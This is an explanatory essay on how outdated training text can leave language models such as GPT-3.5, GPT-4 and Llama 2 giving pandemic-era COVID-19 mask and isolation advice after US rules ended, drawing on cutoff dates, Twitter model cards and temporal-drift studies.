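# Language models and COVID-19 norms after the restrictions ended

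## Which COVID-19 rules came and went, and which models were trained in between?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models. For several of the models behind the first widely used chatbots, the training text ended in 2021 or 2022, when the United States still had mask, vaccination and testing rules for COVID-19 or had only just lifted them. People were still asking these models about masks, tests and isolation in 2023 and 2024, after most of the rules had ended. The models may therefore have given them advice from the height of the pandemic. Whether a model could do so depends on when the rules came and went and when its training text ended.

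### The rules in the United States

The US Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that everyone wear a mask outside the home. President Trump said he would not follow the advice, telling reporters, "It is only a recommendation, voluntary" (Foster and Mundell, 2020, *CDC urges all Americans to wear face masks as death count rises*). A federal rule with legal force came ten months later, when CDC (2021) announced that travelers would have to wear masks on planes, trains, buses and taxis, and in airports and stations, from the start of February 2021. In January CDC had also extended a negative-test requirement to all air passengers entering the country.

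In March 2021 CDC advised that fully vaccinated people could meet one another indoors without masks, and on 13 May it extended this to most settings. The Delta variant became dominant in June, and on 27 July, according to CDC's museum timeline of the pandemic, the agency again advised everyone in areas of substantial or high transmission to wear a mask indoors, vaccinated or not. On 9 September President Biden announced that large employers would have to require either vaccination or weekly tests. The Supreme Court blocked that plan in January 2022.

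By then the Omicron variant had become dominant, and the country was reporting nearly a million new infections in a single day. Even so, the CDC had already shortened its recommended isolation period on 27 December 2021, from ten days to five, followed by five days of wearing a mask.

Most of the mandates ended in the spring of 2022. Hawaii was the last state to announce an end to its universal indoor mask mandate, effective 26 March. On 18 April, in *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. Biden* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that CDC's transport mask order exceeded the agency's statutory powers. The Transportation Security Administration stopped enforcing the order the same day, as Schlangenstein (2022) reported. The government appealed, but the appeals court declared the case moot in June 2023, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *The CDC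 Mast Mandate and Mootness* (2023), so it never decided whether CDC had the power to issue the order. In June 2022 CDC stopped requiring a test before flights to the United States. In August it loosened its general guidance and, among other changes, stopped advising people to quarantine after an exposure.

The World Health Organization (WHO) ended its global emergency on 5 May 2023, and the US emergency expired on 11 May. It would be easy to take that second date for the day the restrictions ended, but few restrictions were left to end. The main federal one was a vaccination requirement for foreign air travelers, which the White House lifted at the same time. The changes that HHS (2023) listed are mostly about money and data:

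- Private insurers no longer had to cover COVID-19 tests without charge to the patient, and Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, stopped paying for over-the-counter tests.
- Certain waivers of Medicare and Medicaid rules, which had given hospitals and nursing homes more room to expand, came to an end.
- HHS lost its express authority to require test results from laboratories, and hospitals moved from daily to weekly reports.

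Access to vaccines and to treatments such as Paxlovid stayed largely the same, and most of Medicare's telehealth arrangements continued through 2024. The list includes no mask or distancing rules. The last statewide mask mandate had ended more than thirteen months earlier.

One more piece of guidance outlived the emergency. CDC kept the five-day isolation period until 1 March 2024, when it began advising people with any respiratory virus to stay home until their symptoms were improving and they had gone 24 hours without a fever. (Federal vaccine advice has moved again since, amid open dispute in 2025 and 2026.)

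### Mandate, recommendation and social norm

"Rules" here covers mandates, recommendations and social norms. A mandate has legal force, like the transport order, under which an airline could turn away a passenger who refused a mask. A recommendation is official advice without legal force, like the mask advice of April 2020. A social norm is what people in a group do and expect of one another, whatever the law says. The elbow bump is a pandemic example. No federal law banned the handshake, but for a year or two many people avoided shaking hands and expected others to do the same.

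Masks in airports show how legal rules, official advice and custom can diverge. On 17 April 2022, travelers had to wear them. By 3 May, it was no longer true that travelers had to wear masks, though CDC still recommended them in indoor transport hubs. Nobody could enforce that recommendation, and whether travelers followed it depended on local custom. A receded norm is one that rose, peaked and then weakened or vanished. Its end is harder to date than a mandate's because nobody announces it.

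### The models

Developers train a chatbot's model in two main stages. The model first learns to predict words across an enormous collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, provides most of the facts in its answers. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples or human ratings, which shapes how it answers. OpenAI (2022) described how this worked for ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they ranked alternative replies by quality. OpenAI used those rankings to build a reward model, which scores replies, and then adjusted the chatbot toward replies that scored well.

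A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its maker gives for the end of its training text, but a single date can mislead. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta pretrained its Llama 2 model on data up to September 2022 and fine-tuned it partly on data from as late as July 2023. A model's knowledge of a particular subject may also end well before the stated date, at what researchers call its effective cutoff.

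OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in 2020, but the model's training text ended in 2019, before the first known cases of COVID-19. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page.

ChatGPT's training cutoff is less certain. OpenAI launched it free of charge on 30 November 2022 (the announcement is in Willison (2025)), using a model from its GPT-3.5 series. The company wrote that this series finished training in early 2022, but that date doesn't show how recent the training text was. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page, which covers the version sold to developers, gives a text cutoff of 1 September 2021, even for the latest version. However, Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT knowledge cutoff dates extended* (2023) reported that OpenAI had moved GPT-3.5's cutoff to January 2022, and users on OpenAI's forum had got the same date from ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT's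 own answers are weak evidence. Microsoft, which sells the same models, warns that they cannot answer questions about themselves and sends customers to the documentation instead. September 2021 therefore looks better supported, though OpenAI may have run something slightly newer inside ChatGPT.

GPT-4 became available to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's documentation gave its cutoff as "up to Sep 2021", according to a user who quoted it in the forum thread *What is the actual cutoff date for GPT-4?* GPT-4 Turbo followed in November 2023 with knowledge of world events up to April 2023, according to OpenAI's announcement, which is quoted in another thread, *Data cutoff date in 1106 models*. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for anyone to download under its license, so it has no shutdown date.

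Side by side, the two timelines run like this:

| Date | US rules and official advice | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None | GPT-3's text ends |
| Jan–Apr 2020 | HHS declares an emergency; CDC recommends masks | |
| Mid-2020 | | OpenAI opens GPT-3 to developers |
| Jan–Feb 2021 | CDC orders masks on public transport and tests before flights to the US | |
| May 2021 | CDC drops masks for vaccinated people in most settings | |
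| July 2021 | CDC advises masks indoors again in high-transmission areas | |
| Sept 2021 | White House announces vaccine-or-test plan (9 Sept) | Stated cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo (1 Sept) and GPT-4 |
| Dec 2021 | CDC cuts isolation from ten days to five | |
| Early 2022 | Supreme Court blocks the vaccine-or-test plan; last statewide mask mandate ends (26 Mar) | GPT-3.5 series finishes training; January is the disputed later cutoff |
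| Apr 2022 | Court strikes down the transport mask order | |
| June 2022 | CDC ends tests before flights | |
| Aug 2022 | CDC loosens general guidance | |
| Sept 2022 | | Llama 2's pretraining text ends |
| Nov 2022 | | ChatGPT opens, free, on GPT-3.5 |
| Mar 2023 | | GPT-4 reaches paying ChatGPT users |
| Apr 2023 | | Stated cutoff of the first GPT-4 Turbo |
| May 2023 | WHO and US emergencies end | |
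| July 2023 | | Meta releases Llama 2 |
| Nov 2023 | | OpenAI releases GPT-4 Turbo |
| Jan 2024 | | OpenAI shuts down GPT-3 |
| Mar 2024 | CDC drops five-day isolation | |
| July 2024 | | GPT-4o mini replaces GPT-3.5 in free ChatGPT |
| Apr 2025 | | GPT-4 leaves ChatGPT |
| Oct 2026 | | Scheduled end of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo for developers |

### Where the cutoffs fall

The training text stops in September 2021, during the Delta wave and about five weeks after CDC brought back its indoor mask advice. If it had stopped in mid-June, the latest official advice in it would have been that vaccinated people could mostly leave their masks off. A cutoff of 1 September would exclude the vaccine-or-test plan, which was announced eight days later, but "up to Sep 2021" might include it. Either way, the text could not contain the Supreme Court's decision to block the plan, the five-day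 isolation period, or the end of any rule still in force that autumn.

The dispute over GPT-3.5's cutoff hardly matters here, because COVID-19 rules were still in force in January 2022, in the middle of the Omicron wave. The transport order was still in effect, the last states had not yet lifted their indoor mandates, and CDC was updating its mask guidance to stress fit and consistent wear.

The stated cutoffs for Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo come after the court struck down the transport order and after CDC's August 2022 guidance, so their training text could cover the lifting of restrictions as well as their introduction. GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff still falls a few weeks before the US emergency ended.

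### How long people used the older models

OpenAI launched ChatGPT seven months after the transport mask order ended in the United States, and no statewide indoor mask mandate has been in force there since the launch. For a little over seventeen months, until 13 May 2024, free users had only GPT-3.5. OpenAI then gave them limited use of a newer model, GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 as the fallback once they reached their limit, as Digital Trends reported. The fallback lasted until 18 July 2024, when OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with a newer small model, as announced in *GPT‑4o mini* (2024). Free users therefore got answers from a model with a 2021 or early 2022 cutoff for between seventeen and twenty months, depending on how one counts the fallback period. More than a year of that came after the US emergency had ended.

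For much of 2023, users could not have ChatGPT check the current rules. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes*, paying subscribers got web browsing in May 2023, lost it in July and regained it in late September. Free users got it only with GPT-4o, according to Android Authority. These dates establish who was exposed to old text and for how long, but transcripts are needed to show how the models answered questions about masks.

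GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was trained on the old text, stayed available even longer outside ChatGPT. Developers could build it into their own products through OpenAI's API, its paid programming interface, and OpenAI scheduled the last version to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI's November 2026 list of pending shutdowns no longer includes it, so it presumably closed on time, a little over five years after its stated training cutoff. Far fewer people were probably using it by then, as OpenAI had recommended since July 2024 that developers switch to GPT-4o mini, which was cheaper and more capable.

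Five-day isolation had already ended when free users got GPT-4o mini, but the model's stated cutoff of October 2023 was too early for its training text to include the change.

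## Can a newer model be further from today's norms than an older one?

A model with a later knowledge cutoff can be further from today's norms than a model with an earlier one if the norm in question rose and then receded. The usual assumption that the later model is closer to the present is safe for knowledge that accumulates, such as election results. Simple arithmetic shows when it fails for norms.

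Let n(t) be the strength of a norm at date t, from 0 (nobody follows it or expects others to) to 1 (everybody does). A model has a cutoff c, and somebody uses it at a later date d. If the model reflects the norm as it stood at the cutoff, then

gap = |n(d) − n(c)|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so an overcautious model and a careless one can have the same gap. If a model's effective cutoff for a subject is earlier than its stated one, c is the effective cutoff.

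If a norm has moved in only one direction, an older model with cutoff c₁ is at least as far from today's norm as a newer one with cutoff c₂. This is because n(c₁) ≤ n(c₂) ≤ n(d) if the norm has only strengthened. If it has only weakened, the inequalities reverse and the conclusion is the same.

A norm that rises and falls breaks this rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strength of mask-wearing was 0 in 2019, 0.9 in September 2021 and 0.1 in mid-2023. For somebody using two models in mid-2023, the gaps are:

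- 2019 cutoff: |0.1 − 0| = 0.1
- September 2021 cutoff: |0.1 − 0.9| = 0.8

The newer model is eight times as far from today's norm as the older one. In September 2021 it was the closer model, with a gap of 0 against the older model's 0.9. The older model became closer when the norm fell below 0.45, halfway between the levels at the two cutoffs. A third model with a cutoff in spring 2023 would probably be closer than either, so the problem comes from a cutoff near the peak, and a late enough cutoff removes it.

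The 2019 model in this example is close to today's norms only by luck. Its training text contains nothing about the virus, so it has no basis for saying how long someone with COVID-19 should isolate. It would have given the same pre-pandemic answers in September 2021, when they were far from the norms of the time, and it would give them again in a new wave.

The formula also treats a model as a snapshot of one date. Real models learn from text written over many years, and how much the older text affects them depends partly on how developers train them.

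### Twitter models updated every quarter

The closest thing to a test of this arithmetic is a series of small models trained on Twitter posts. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) further trained an existing language model, RoBERTa-base, on 90 million tweets from before 2020. Every three months after that, they updated the model with another 4.2 million tweets and saved a copy each time. They sampled evenly across the hours of each day and removed near-duplicates and the most active one percent of accounts, assuming many were bots. They filtered the tweets by language but not by country, so the series doesn't track US rules specifically.

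RoBERTa learns by filling in blanks. The training program hides a word in a sentence, and the model uses the words on both sides to give every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the missing one. This makes it easy to compare versions by giving each one the same sentence with the same blank and seeing how the probabilities change from quarter to quarter.

Cardiff NLP, the university group that publishes the models, has a documentation page (a "model card") for each version that lists the model's five most likely words for the blank in a few test sentences. Two of these sentences relate to the pandemic: "I keep forgetting to bring a ..." and "So glad I'm ... vaccinated." The figures below come from nine cards. The first is Cardiff NLP's *Twitter 2021 90M (RoBERTa-base)*, which despite its title describes the model whose training tweets end in 2019. The others are for June 2020, September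 2020, March 2021, June 2021, September 2021, December 2021, March 2022 and September 2022.

| Tweets end | Probability of "mask" (rank) | Probability of "fully" (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2019 | outside the top five | 15.5% (3rd) |
| June 2020 | 13.3% (1st) | 8.0% (3rd) |
| Sept 2020 | 18.1% (1st) | 9.0% (3rd) |
| Mar 2021 | 7.6% (1st) | 7.4% (3rd) |
| June 2021 | 6.3% (1st) | 45.2% (1st) |
| Sept 2021 | 6.8% (1st) | 39.3% (1st) |
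| Dec 2021 | 4.8% (1st) | 33.2% (1st) |
| Mar 2022 | 4.6% (2nd) | 34.4% (1st) |
| Sept 2022 | outside the top five | 12.1% (3rd) |

Both words rise and fall, but they peak at different times. "Mask" is highest in September 2020. "Fully" jumps from 7.4% to 45.2% between March and June 2021, when the CDC relaxed its mask advice for vaccinated people.

If September 2022 is the present and that month's model stands in for n(d), the 2019 model's probability for "fully" is off by 3.4 percentage points, the June 2021 model's by 33 and the March 2022 model's by 22. A model almost three years old is therefore closer than one six months old. Luck contributes to this result, as it did in the invented example. There were no COVID-19 vaccines to tweet about in 2019, so the 2019 model's 15.5% presumably reflects tweets about flu shots, children and pets.

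The result for "mask" is less clear because the cards give no figure for words outside the top five. Its figure must be lower than the fifth word's, so it is below 2.7% in 2019 and below 4.0% in September 2022. The 2019 model is therefore off by at most 4 points, and the September 2020 model by at least 14. The June 2021 model is off by between 2.3 and 6.3 points, which overlaps with the 2019 model's range, so the cards don't show which of the two is closer.

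The cards and the paper also conflict. The paper prints the top three words for the same sentences, and "mask" appears among them only for the second and third quarters of 2020. For mid-2021 the paper lists "bag", "charger" and "lighter", while the card for June 2021 has "mask" first and "book" second. "Book" is near the top on every card but appears nowhere in the paper's list. The difference may come from spacing, because the sample code in Cardiff NLP's *TimeLMs* repository leaves a space before the full stop and the cards don't. Small changes like this can shift a model's predictions, but nobody appears to have confirmed that explanation. Both sources show "mask" surging in the spring of 2020 and later receding, and "fully" leading from the second quarter of 2021 to the end of that year. They differ on how long "mask" stayed on top, so the "fully" figures are the safer evidence.

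All of these figures are word predictions in single sentences, not advice. A model that ranks "mask" first is only completing a sentence about forgetting something. How often people mention a thing can also differ from how widely the norm is held. Tweets about forgotten masks may become rarer because people have stopped wearing masks, or because carrying one has become too ordinary to mention. "Fully" is an even weaker measure, because people tend to announce a vaccination once, when they get it, so the word could become rarer on Twitter even while support for vaccination held steady.

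### Fit to new text in general

For their main measurement, Loureiro and colleagues set aside 300,000 tweets from each quarter and scored every model on them by pseudo-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The scoring program hides each token (a word or part of a word) in turn and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct one. It averages these logarithms over the text, reverses the sign and takes the exponential. Lower scores are better, and a score of 4 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

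On this measure, where lower scores are better, the models age almost exactly as expected. The version trained on tweets through March 2020 scores 4.521 on tweets from that quarter and 5.140 on tweets from the last quarter of 2021, which is 13.7% worse. In the six quarters between, its score is 2.3%, 3.9%, 3.8%, 7.5%, 9.5% and 11.5% worse than in the first. On tweets from late 2021, each of the nine versions scores better than the one before it, from 5.362 for the 2019 model to 4.463 for the newest.

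Newer versions were also trained on more tweets in total, which could explain part of their lead. To check, Loureiro and colleagues trained an extra version with twice the usual number of tweets from the third quarter of 2021, so that its total matched the fourth-quarter version's. On fourth-quarter tweets, the ordinary third-quarter version scored 4.565, the extra version 4.534 and the fourth-quarter version 4.463 (lower is better). By that comparison, extra volume accounts for about three tenths of the improvement and newer text for the rest.

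Earlier work on news articles found the same pattern. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on an equal amount of text that included 2018 and 2019. They then tested both on articles from those two years. On the largest news collection, the model with the older text did 16% worse, and the gap grew for later articles. Making the model larger did not solve the problem. Performance declined faster on politics and sports than on lifestyle topics.

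These results and the "fully" figures are compatible. Perplexity is an average over every word in a very large sample, and each quarter brings new names, events and slang that were not in an old model's training data. These push the average up, even while the figures for a few words rise and then fall. So a model can age steadily overall even if one norm reverses, and such a reversal is no reason to prefer a 2019 model for anything else. The perplexity tests also stop at the end of 2021, before most of the restrictions had ended, so they could not have captured much of the retreat.

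Later versions of the model usually do better than earlier ones, even on old tweets, because they have had more training, but spring 2020 is an exception. The version whose training data ends in June 2020 scores 4.439 on tweets from April to June of that year, where lower is better. The next version scores 4.525 on the same tweets, and the version from the end of 2021, after five more updates, still scores 4.455. People seem to have written unusually during the first lockdowns, and the updates seem to have pushed some of that language out of the model.

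### Pooled and incremental training

The quarterly models were trained incrementally. Most chatbot models began their training differently. Lazaridou and colleagues describe the standard practice as collecting one large crawl of the web and splitting it into training and test sets without regard to date. This pooled training has no final stage in which the model sees only the newest text.

Cardiff NLP also trained a pooled model on tweets from January 2018 to December 2022. According to *Twitter 2022 154M*, this model ranks "mask" first for one prompt, at 10.5%, and "fully" first for another, at 37.1%. The incremental model from September 2022 gives "fully" 12.1% and leaves "mask" out of its top five. The pooled model's data ends three months later, but its predictions look more like those of 2021.

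This comparison has two serious confounds. The pooled model is built on RoBERTa-large, a bigger network than the RoBERTa-base used for the quarterly series, and size may affect how a network spreads its probabilities, whatever the dates of its text. The updates also grew. Judging by the tweet counts in the repository, the September 2022 model was built from the December 2021 one in three updates of 15 million tweets each, while earlier updates had 4.2 million. It therefore saw about 45 million tweets from 2022, instead of fewer than 13 million under the old schedule, and that alone could have made "mask" and "fully" fall faster.

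One more card offers evidence about the effect of update size, but its date is uncertain. Cardiff NLP's *Twitter June 2022 (RoBERTa-base, 154M)* describes a model with the larger updates that gives "mask" 3.9% and "fully" 27.6%, but the code on the card loads a model named for March. If the predictions come from the March model, the larger updates lowered both percentages compared with the ordinary March model, which has 4.6% and 34.4%. If they come from the June model, the three extra months could explain the drop.

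A fairer comparison is between two models with the same architecture, each trained on 123.86 million tweets ending in December 2021. One received the tweets of 2020 and 2021 in eight quarterly updates. The other received them in a single update, so only those two years are pooled. According to Cardiff NLP's *Twitter 2021 124M (RoBERTa-base)*, the pooled model gives "mask" a probability of 8.4% and "fully" 39.6%. The incremental model gives them 4.8% and 33.2%. These differences are smaller than those with the large model but in the same direction, and here neither network size nor the amount of text can explain them.

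Incremental training picks up new trends quickly and loses them quickly, while pooled training is slower to do both. The third test sentence on the model cards, "Looking forward to watching ... Game tonight!", shows the difference. The television series *Squid Game* was a worldwide hit in the autumn of 2021. The incremental model from that December ranks "Squid" first, at 34.2%, while its pooled counterpart gives the word only 2.9%. By March 2022, "Squid" had dropped out of the incremental model's top five.

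The perplexity scores support this on a much larger sample. The pooled version does clearly better than the incremental version on tweets from the second quarter of 2020 (4.297 against 4.455, where lower is better) and slightly worse on tweets from the last quarter of 2021 (4.489 against 4.463). Loureiro and colleagues suggest that a single training run suits earlier periods and quarterly updates suit the most recent one, though they say the question needs more analysis. They also consider the differences too small to count as serious forgetting.

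Researchers have since tried updating larger models on ordinary web text. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on 114 successive snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found that on general web text, incremental training could match retraining from scratch with 2.6 times less computation, provided each update included a fixed share of older pages, a technique called replay. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that models updated on text from after their cutoffs forget little, and that the balance of benefits and drawbacks depends on the quality of the new data.

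Both studies treat forgetting as a problem, which is reasonable for most of what a model learns. But after a norm has receded, a model has to give less weight to what it learned when the norm was at its peak. Replaying pages from 2020 and 2021 would probably slow this change, unless the updates also included enough text written after the norm had weakened.

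## Why would training hold a model at the height of the pandemic?

The stated cutoff may be enough to explain the behavior of the free version of ChatGPT, because the rules were still in force at that date. Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo are harder to explain, because their training text also covers the end of most mandates. They could still give advice from 2021 if older text outweighs newer text, or if fine-tuning favors older answers. Researchers have measured several parts of this explanation, but almost never on COVID-19 rules.

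### How much people wrote, and when

News coverage of the pandemic peaked very early. The GDELT Project's *Global News Coverage Of Covid-19 Continues To Decline* puts the peak at 22 March 2020, when more than half of all news coverage worldwide mentioned COVID-19, and reports a later fall to just over a quarter. The Economist's *The biggest story ever?* (2020) found that 80% of the magazine's own articles mentioned the disease in late March. The share was lower over a longer period. *Quantifying Online News Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* classified almost 4.5 million online articles from January to October 2020, in six languages, and found that 25.3% were about COVID-19.

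News coverage of COVID-19 fell even when the virus was spreading. *Pandemic Pulse* (2020), which gathered 7.6 million articles up to the end of May 2020, shows coverage dropping from its March peak while new US cases were still climbing to their April high, probably because news outlets were most interested in what was new. Joseph, Horne and colleagues (2021) studied 757,053 articles from 310 local newspapers between April 2020 and February 2021 in *Local News Online and COVID in the U.S.* The volume of COVID-19 coverage at first followed the national death rate, but the link weakened as the 2020 elections and other politics took up more of the news. Television coverage also declined almost steadily from the spring of 2020 and dropped sharply when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to The GDELT Project's *Television News Coverage Of Covid-19 Continues To Decline* (2022). The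 last state mask mandates and the transport mask order ended only weeks after the invasion.

Monthly counts allow a rough check of whether imposing rules led to more text than lifting them. The figures below are for online news articles that use words such as "coronavirus", "COVID" or "pandemic" at least twice, and they come from an archive that stops at the end of 2022.

| Month | US rules and advice | Articles |
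|---|---|---|
| Apr 2020 | CDC recommends masks | 160,599 |
| Feb 2021 | Transport mask order takes effect | 56,103 |
| May 2021 | CDC drops masks for vaccinated people in most settings | 62,330 |
| July 2021 | CDC advises masks indoors again | 51,792 |
| Jan 2022 | Supreme Court blocks the vaccine-or-test plan | 77,579 |
| Apr 2022 | Court strikes down the transport mask order | 28,752 |
| Aug 2022 | CDC loosens its general guidance | 21,577 |

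The month when the transport order began has about twice as many articles as the month when it ended. But coverage was falling anyway, and the opposite happened in 2021, when the month CDC relaxed its mask advice had more articles than the month it tightened it again. Only April 2020 and January 2022 have more articles than the months on either side of them, and the first lockdowns and the Omicron wave explain those peaks better than any rule does. If rule changes drew extra text, the effect is too small to see in these totals. The archive also includes articles from outside the United States, and it drew on fewer websites by late 2022, which may exaggerate the decline.

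Nobody appears to have compared the number of articles about new rules with the number about lifted ones, which would be a proper test. The closest measurement is in *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?* (Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook, 2020), which found that stories about rising cases outnumbered stories about falling cases by 5.5 to 1, even in periods when cases were falling. The same preference for bad news might have led news outlets to cover the start of a mandate more than its end. But many people thought the end of a mandate was bad news, so the ratio may not apply to coverage of rules.

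About half of the archive's articles date from 2020, and only about 8% from May to December 2022, after the transport order had ended. This is a reason to expect old answers, but not necessarily answers from the strictest period, because GDELT's peak came before CDC had recommended masks.

Scientific papers kept appearing for longer. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* finds that journals published about 10,000 articles on COVID-19 a month from May 2020 onward, while preprints, which scientists post before peer review, peaked that month at more than 4,000 and then declined. *The long COVID research literature* counts over 41,000 articles in the PubMed database for 2020 and over 85,000 for 2021. Few of these papers are about rules. *COVID-19 literature surveillance* reports that by March 2022 reviewers had tagged 8,737 primary studies as dealing with public health interventions and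 48,179 as having clinical data.

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages rather than newspapers or journals, and there seem to be no comparable monthly figures for web pages. So although the early peak in news coverage is well measured, its effect on any chatbot is an inference.

### Sentences without dates

Suppose a museum's website carried the sentence "Masks are required indoors" in September 2021. The museum dropped the rule the following spring, but copies of the page survived in web archives, on travel sites and in old event listings. The sentence is in the present tense and has no date. If the page has a date, it is usually somewhere else, and a program that collects text for training may not keep it. A model learning to predict the next word therefore learns the same thing from the sentence whether or not the rule is still in force.

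Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal*, warn that data without timestamps can hide a clear rise or fall inside an average. The earlier snapshot formula can be changed to show this. Let v(t) be the amount of text about a norm that people wrote in month t, with n(t) as the norm's strength, as before. A model that ignored dates altogether would learn

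n̄ = Σ v(t) n(t) / Σ v(t)

with both sums running over every month up to the cutoff. This is an average of the norm's past strength in which the months with the most text count most.

For the transport mask order, n is 1 for the fifteen months from February 2021 to April 2022 and 0 for the rest of 2022, with the archive's monthly counts as a proxy for v. For a model whose text ran from February 2021 to December 2022, the average is 0.83. The snapshot formula would have given 0, which is correct because the order had been over for eight months by December 2022. If every month had the same amount of text, the average would be 0.65. Most of the error in this example therefore comes from mixing the months together, and the fall in coverage adds to it.

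The example assumes that statements about the order rose and fell with coverage in general, which nobody has checked. It also leaves out a habit that would plausibly make the problem worse, though its effect is unmeasured. People write a rule down on signs, booking pages and invitations while it applies, but usually just delete it when it ends. Few shops announce that customers may come in without a mask.

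Real models do better than the formula predicts, because a lot of text contains clues to its date and models can learn from them. How well they use those clues depends partly on which versions of a page they were trained on.

### Old pages in new crawls

The best evidence on old versions comes from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for finding a model's effective cutoff for a given source. The researchers saved monthly copies of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the start of every copy (lower is better) and averaged the results by month. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average, on the reasoning that a model best predicts the version it was trained on most.

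RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's first Llama model, was trained on text that included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but it fit the articles as they stood almost four years earlier, in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training text and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, and that most had come in through the Common Crawl web archive. A new crawl collects whatever is online, including old copies on other sites, so a crawl from 2023 contains Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016.

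Developers run programs to remove duplicates, but these programs miss many of them. Cheng and colleagues found pairs of documents that differed only in their spacing. FalconRW's training data excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained copies from elsewhere, so the model fit Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020.

The lag does not always occur. Three models trained on a dataset called the Pile had an effective cutoff almost exactly matching the March 2020 date of its Wikipedia copy, because the Pile's makers had deliberately included that copy three times. Training on a version of the Pile without the extra copies produced an earlier effective cutoff. Model size did not affect the cutoff.

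There was also little sign of a lag for *New York Times* articles, which the newspaper mostly leaves alone after publication. The problem arises with pages that people keep rewriting, and official COVID-19 guidance was probably closer to Wikipedia in this respect. CDC repeatedly revised its advice on masks and isolation, and each revision could leave old copies on other sites. Cheng and colleagues did not test this. They left out topics that had no Wikipedia article in 2016, so the article on COVID-19 cannot have been in their sample. No version of a page on COVID-19 dates back to 2019, so any outdated copies would have to come from the pandemic itself.

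Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) also looked for cutoffs. In *LLMLagBench*, they asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to look for dates when the average grade changed abruptly.

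Many models had two such dates. For the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they were 17 September 2021 and 9 April 2022. The first supports OpenAI's stated cutoff. The second suggests that the training data also included a smaller amount of later text, which might help explain the disputed January 2022 date. Even this later text seems to end nine days before the court struck down the transport mask order.

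Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with a stated cutoff of January 2025, showed breaks in February 2023 and December 2024. Its average grade was 1.25 before the first break, 0.93 between the two and 0.05 afterward. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have done the main training on text up to early 2023 and added a smaller selection of later material. But the model also declined 28.7% of questions in the first period and 46.8% in the second, so some of the drop may reflect learned caution rather than missing knowledge.

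At least a dozen models, from nine developers, had their first break in that same month, February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have chosen the same date independently. Perhaps the web text they all collect became scarcer at that point, or perhaps the benchmark's questions became harder. If the models' knowledge does decline there, they were trained on relatively little text from the period when the US emergency ended and the CDC dropped five-day isolation, even when their stated cutoffs are later. The benchmark does not score health guidance separately, so this too is an inference.

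### The year a model answers for

A model may have seen the newest information and still not use it. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues tested this with questions whose answers change over time. They extracted tables from Wikipedia that had entries for every year from 2010 to 2023, had GPT-4 write questions about them, and took the answers from the tables. They kept the 20,148 questions that had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. In a hand check of 200, 92.5% were correct.

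The questions contain no dates, so a model has to implicitly choose a year. Zhao and colleagues compared each of the model's answers with the correct answer for every year from 2000 to 2023. They scored the word overlap using F1. If p is the fraction of the model's words that are in the correct answer and r is the fraction of the correct answer's words that the model gave, then F1 = 2pr/(p + r), reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. The year with the highest score is, in effect, the year the model is answering for.

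The largest Llama 2 model has a stated cutoff of September 2022, but it did best on the answers for 2019, scoring about 23, compared with 19.8 for 2021 and 17.2 for 2022. Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT-3.5 Turbo version of ChatGPT, which did best on the answers for 2021, the year of its stated cutoff, scoring 23.8.

They then tried to move Llama 2's answers forward to 2022. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five worked examples to each question raised its score for 2022 from 17.2 to 27.4. Fine-tuning did slightly better. They trained the model to give the 2022 answers to 5,000 questions it already had some chance of answering correctly, again without mentioning a year. On separate test questions, the score rose to 27.9, a gain of 62%. They also trained a version to give its most recent answer when it lacked one for 2022. This version scored 25.7 for 2022 but did better on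 earlier years.

So the model had learned many of the newer answers during pretraining but was not giving them. The gain was no larger on test questions that resembled the training questions, which counts against the explanation that fine-tuning taught the model new facts. The gain was larger for popular topics than for obscure ones. If that holds for public health rules, models might be relatively easy to update on COVID-19.

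Some of the newer knowledge was weaker, however. Zhao and colleagues tuned copies of the model to different years and scored each one on its own year. The 2019 copy scored 33.0, the 2022 copy 27.9 and the 2023 copy 22.0. They attribute this to the newest facts appearing too rarely in the training text. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so a model with a 2022 cutoff has also trained on three years of later writing about 2019.

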